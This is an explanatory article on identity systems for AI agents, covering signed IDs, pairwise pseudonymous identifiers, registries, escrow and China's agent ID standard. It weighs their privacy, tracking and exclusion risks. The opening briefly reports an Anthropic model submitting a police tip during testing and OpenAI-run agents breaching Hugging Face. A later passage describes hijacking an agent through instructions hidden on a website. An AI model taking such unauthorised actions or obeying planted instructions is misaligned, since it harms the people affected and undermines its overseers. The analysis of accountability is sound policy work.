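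If the tip had carried a signed ID, the police could have known on 18 July that it came from an AI system run by Anthropic. A company-wide signature, like those OpenAI's agent already uses, would have been enough for that. The instance identifier would have helped Anthropic find the right session among its tests and check which other websites that session had visited. But someone at the police department would first have had to look at the message in the spam folder and report it. A filter that recognised the ID and notified Anthropic automatically could have shortened the delay considerably.

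An ID would not have stopped the model from sending the form. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such submissions whether or not the website can read an ID.

In the other incident, agents that OpenAI was running breached Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. At first, no one knew who was responsible. An ID could have shortened that period only if the agents' requests had carried one, and Hugging Face could not have relied on intruders to identify themselves. Under the 2024 proposal, the deployer's software attaches the ID, so the agent does not have to cooperate as long as all its requests pass through that software. If an agent finds another route to the internet, its requests arrive without an ID, and the victim has to trace them by other means.

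## How could IDs fail or cause harm, and what answers exist?

### When an ID leads to the wrong conclusion

A digital signature protects an ID against tampering and spoofing, but only while the right people control the keys and accounts. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues note that IDs could be stolen. Suppose someone gets Ana's password, opens her travel assistant and uses it to buy €3,000 of gift cards with a stolen bank card. Every request carries a valid ID, so when the police ask the deployer who was using that session, the deployer names Ana.

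Her best defence is evidence from outside the ID, such as a login from an unfamiliar device. If the thief had instead stolen the deployer's private key, the deployer might find that none of its sessions had produced the signed requests, which would help to clear her. In both cases, an investigator who took the ID as proof would accuse an innocent person.

A hotel could also report the wrong agent, by mistake or on purpose. Whoever runs the incident database could require a copy of the signed request with each report, to confirm that the agent sent the request. But the database would then hold more of Ana's data.

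An accurate ID doesn't help if people ignore it. Chan and colleagues point out that people sometimes ignore signs that a website is untrustworthy. Software could check IDs for them, as browsers check whether certificates are valid, but it is unclear which facts about an AI system should justify turning it away. Test results are especially easy to misread. A hotel clerk who sees that an assistant resisted 98% of attacks in a laboratory is unlikely to know that it may do much worse against an attacker who has studied it.

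Attributes can also go out of date, as the GPT-4 system card had by April 2024. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits. An annual audit would be too infrequent for a system whose model changes every few months. But the ID could include both the current model version and the version its system card describes, so that the recipient's software could detect a mismatch.

Users might also lend their IDs. Chan and colleagues expect some reluctance, because a borrower could do lasting damage to an ID's reputation, but this is a weak deterrent if the owner can get a new ID for free. Without lending an ID, a user could have their agent buy something for a person whom the shop has banned, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. Chan and colleagues see no easy way to prevent such purchases, and leave open how common or harmful they would be.

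### Starting again with a new ID

If a service blocks `travel1:b1`, it blocks only that chat, and Ben can open another and get `travel1:b2`, which has no ancestors and no incidents. In the June 2024 version of their paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that service providers limit the privileges of instances they haven't dealt with before and give better service to those with a history of good behaviour. The October version omits this passage.

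Such limits are hard to set. If a hotel site allows each unfamiliar instance ten requests an hour, an attacker with 1,000 new sessions can still send 10,000. The site could set one limit for all unfamiliar instances from the same deployer, but then the attacker could use up the whole allowance and lock out honest users of the same assistant. The deployer can help more, because it can see that one account has opened 1,000 sessions.

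Much of the burden of restricting new IDs would fall on honest newcomers, and with chat sessions almost everyone is a newcomer. If Ana opens a new chat for each trip, her assistant has no history with the hotel, even if she has booked there many times. She would have to accept restricted service every time or keep one conversation going for months. The long conversation would build up a good record, but that would make its ID worth stealing or buying. It would also leave a longer trail of her activity and give attackers more chances to plant instructions in it.

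The site could judge Ana's account instead of her session, but it would then need a way to recognise her across sessions. An instance identifier does not provide one, and adding one would make her easier to track.

### What an ID can reveal about its user

Records connected to the identifier `travel1:a1` may contain information about Ana, even though the identifier itself does not. Chan and colleagues give the example of timestamps and other details in incident reports. If a report states that `travel1:a1` tried to book the last room at a small hotel at 14:05 on a certain Tuesday, the hotel's staff or anyone who obtains the booking records can probably work out who the guest was. The June version suggests that including an instance's exact creation time in its identifier could be useful, but this would add one more detail to match.

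Chan and colleagues also worry about pressure to attach more and more information to IDs. If some patterns of activity turned out to predict abuse, services would want data on everyone's activity. The most sensitive record is probably the deployer's table of which ID belongs to which account. Attackers could steal it, or a government could force the deployer to hand it over. But the deployer needs some such link to shut down a malfunctioning agent and tell the user. Deleting old entries would limit the damage from a leak but would also hamper investigations of old incidents.

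Companies could also use IDs for tracking. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise the same browser on different websites. Georgetown Law's *Digital Fingerprinting* (2026) describes third-party cookies, the kind used for this, as in decline. Safari has blocked them by default since 2020 and Firefox has followed, but Google has kept them in Chrome. Georgetown Law expects other methods of identifying people across sites to replace them.

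An agent's ID could become a very reliable way to track its user, because the deployer attaches and signs it, and the user can't delete it like a cookie. The risk is small for short chats, where each new session gets a new identifier, but much larger for an always-on agent that shops, pays and sends messages under the same ID for a year. The June version of the paper mentions health care, where patients' assistants might talk to hospitals' systems, as a setting that could justify IDs. If a clinic's records leaked, an insurer that had dealt with the same assistant could recognise its ID and link the records to the patient.

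Flanagan argues that agents may reveal more than web browsing does. Someone who visits several airline websites shows an interest in flying. An agent's instructions might reveal that its user needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company needs to know all of this, but someone could piece it together if services could link an agent's activities.

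She accepts that there are good reasons to identify agents, including liability and security. But each purpose may call for different information, and some may not require identification at all. Services such as Amazon also have commercial interests, so they may ask for more information than they need. Reyzelman objects that knowing an agent's identity isn't enough for a site to decide whether to let it in. This makes the privacy problem harder, because much of the information that would help the site decide is about the user.

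### Ranking, manipulation and exclusion

If IDs carried information about users, services could use it to rank people. A bank might find that agents whose users live in a certain district are involved in more fraud, and refuse those agents even though most of their users have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues cite a similar problem with software for detecting toxic language, which can be biased against African American English. They add that such a ranking could be unjust even if the information were causally linked to fraud. Leaving user information out of most IDs would help, but they would consider including it in high-stakes settings, where a wrongful refusal does the most damage.

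A long-running agent is also a way to reach its user. Advertisers could write prompts that get it to recommend their products, political groups could try to influence how its user votes, and governments could try to impose rules on particular agents. Chan and colleagues add in their 2025 paper that IDs could help attackers choose targets. An attacker might learn from a leaked log that one agent pays large invoices every Friday after visiting a supplier's website, then try to hijack that agent by hiding instructions on the site.

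"IDs for AI Systems" discusses what people should be allowed to do with an identifier, including whether they may use it to contact the agent. Deployers could stop some direct approaches by blocking messages from strangers, but this would not protect the agent from a trap on a website it visits anyway.

IDs could also divide the internet. If agents with IDs proved more reliable, users might let their own agents deal only with others that had them. Chan and colleagues see a possible benefit, since parties that trust each other can do more together, but they call the overall consequences unclear. Anyone excluded could be at a severe disadvantage, and people might have to accept the privacy risks of IDs to take part. People who run their own AI systems would probably suffer first, because IDs are so difficult to issue without a deployer. To address this problem, Chan and colleagues recommend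 that services stay open to agents without IDs, but they propose no way to enforce this.

### A different identifier for each service

One answer to the privacy problem is to let a trusted intermediary hold the user's identity. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues compare such an intermediary to an internet provider, which can share information about a customer in a criminal investigation. They warn that even the threat of losing anonymity could endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowing and discourage new ideas. They leave open who should be able to ask for the information, and when.

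Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote that paper, has since helped to develop a fuller design. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe it in an article based on an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and other organisations. An agent would register with a third-party registry and name its principal, the person or company legally responsible for it. It would then receive "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers" (PPIDs), which do not reveal the principal and are different for each service. Someone who needs to trace the agent could ask the registry.

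The registry would also hold an agent profile. Its contents could vary by industry, but Hadfield and colleagues want some entries to be standard:

- A "bill of materials" lists the models behind the agent, the tests it has been through and the company that provides it.
- The principal's entry gives the identity of the person or company for whom the agent ultimately acts.
- The authorisation describes what the agent may do and who approved it.
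- Further fields depend on the setting and might include what the agent is trying to achieve.

Services would decide how much to check. They could ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or query parts of the profile if the agent permits. A neutral third party could hold sensitive data in escrow, including the link between a PPID and a person. That party would disclose some or all of the data only through due process of law, after the agent had caused harm.

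Suppose Ana registers an agent that buys things for her and manages her bill payments. The identifiers and amounts here are invented.

| | Shop | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier it sees | `shop-4m` | `bank-7q` |
| Request | Buy a €20 book | Transfer €5,000 |
| Check | The identifier exists | The identifier exists, and the profile allows transfers of this size |
| What the check reveals | Somebody is responsible for the agent | The limits Ana has set |

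The bank already knows Ana because she has an account there, but the shop learns nothing about her from the identifier. The authorisation also covers Ana's permissions, which are not among the 2024 attributes.

Suppose the agent malfunctions, ordering the same book 40 times and sending the bank 40 transfer requests. If it had a single ID, as in the 2024 proposal, the shop and the bank could compare reports and see that the same agent was responsible. With PPIDs, they would see two unrelated identifiers. Only the registry could connect them, or the deployer if it knows which identifiers its agent uses, so the shop and the bank would have to report to one of these. The registry could then warn the deployer that several services had complained about one agent, without telling the services about each other. Hadfield and colleagues give the registry the job of tracing agents to legal persons,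 but don't discuss this kind of monitoring.

Separate identifiers would make tracking harder but not impossible. If the agent pays for the book from Ana's bank account, the shop and the bank could match their records of the €20 payment by amount and time. Agents may also give away personal details. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) reports 30 vulnerabilities in eight agents that operate web browsers, including cases where an agent entered sensitive personal information into forms. If Ana's agent types her email address into two websites, they can use it to link her activity even if they see different identifiers.

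Copied agents are another difficulty. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system to handle agents that people fork, clone or merge, and to work for an agent that exists for "20 milliseconds or 20 years", but they do not explain how the registry would do this. If each copy had to register, an agent that briefly split into 1,000 copies would need 1,000 registrations, and each copy would need a separate identifier for every service it used. If all the copies shared one PPID at a bank, the bank could not block a hijacked copy without blocking the rest.

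### How much power would the registry have?

A registry would know who is responsible for each agent and could link all the agent's identifiers. If services contacted it before every purchase, it would also learn which businesses each agent dealt with and when. The registry could then track Ana, even though the design would keep shops and banks from doing so. Hadfield and colleagues warn that IDs may expose sensitive information, especially if centralised registries store it.

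The registry would not have to see every transaction if it gave the agent a signed statement that the bank could check without contacting the registry. Hadfield and colleagues note that existing and proposed standards support verifiable claims about an agent and its principal. The bank would still need to check whether the registry had withdrawn the statement, perhaps by downloading a list of withdrawn statements.

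A registry's power to cancel registrations would be considerable. A shop that blocks Ana's agent affects only her purchases there, but if most shops and banks required a PPID, a registry that cancelled her registration could shut the agent out of all of them. A right of appeal and competing registries would help, although having several registries might scatter the reports about one agent among them. Companies could try the design soon because it needs no new law or government body, but without a law, it is unclear who would hear Ana's appeal.

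Escrow has a similar weakness, because it protects people only as well as the legal process that controls it. If a government can obtain the data without a fair hearing, escrow only makes the data easier to find.

China is already setting up a national identity system for AI agents. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, reports that the country's market regulator released a standard in June with a unified identity management framework for all agents. It has seven parts, including one on identity codes. According to state television, the aims are to make interactions between agents secure and to reduce companies' development costs. A single framework could make it easier for the government to demand information later about what people ask their assistants to do, though neither aim requires it.

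A more radical safeguard would be to require full IDs only from agents that businesses and governments run. A personal agent would show a user ID and perhaps its model version, and only a court could order the disclosure of anything else. The case for this exemption is strongest if an authority issues IDs only to agents that it considers safe. To judge an agent's safety, the authority would have to inspect its instructions and stored knowledge, which might include its user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. Such inspections would give an authoritarian state a powerful surveillance system. Chan and colleagues do not make safety a condition for getting an ID, but certifying that an agent is protected against hijacking could require similar access.

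The exemption would not remove the risk of tracking. A user ID that stayed the same across chats would make tracking easier than an instance ID does, so it too would have to differ between services. A hotel also couldn't use a user ID to tell which of Ana's sessions an attacker had hijacked. And it would be hard to decide which rules apply to a freelancer who uses one assistant for work and private life.
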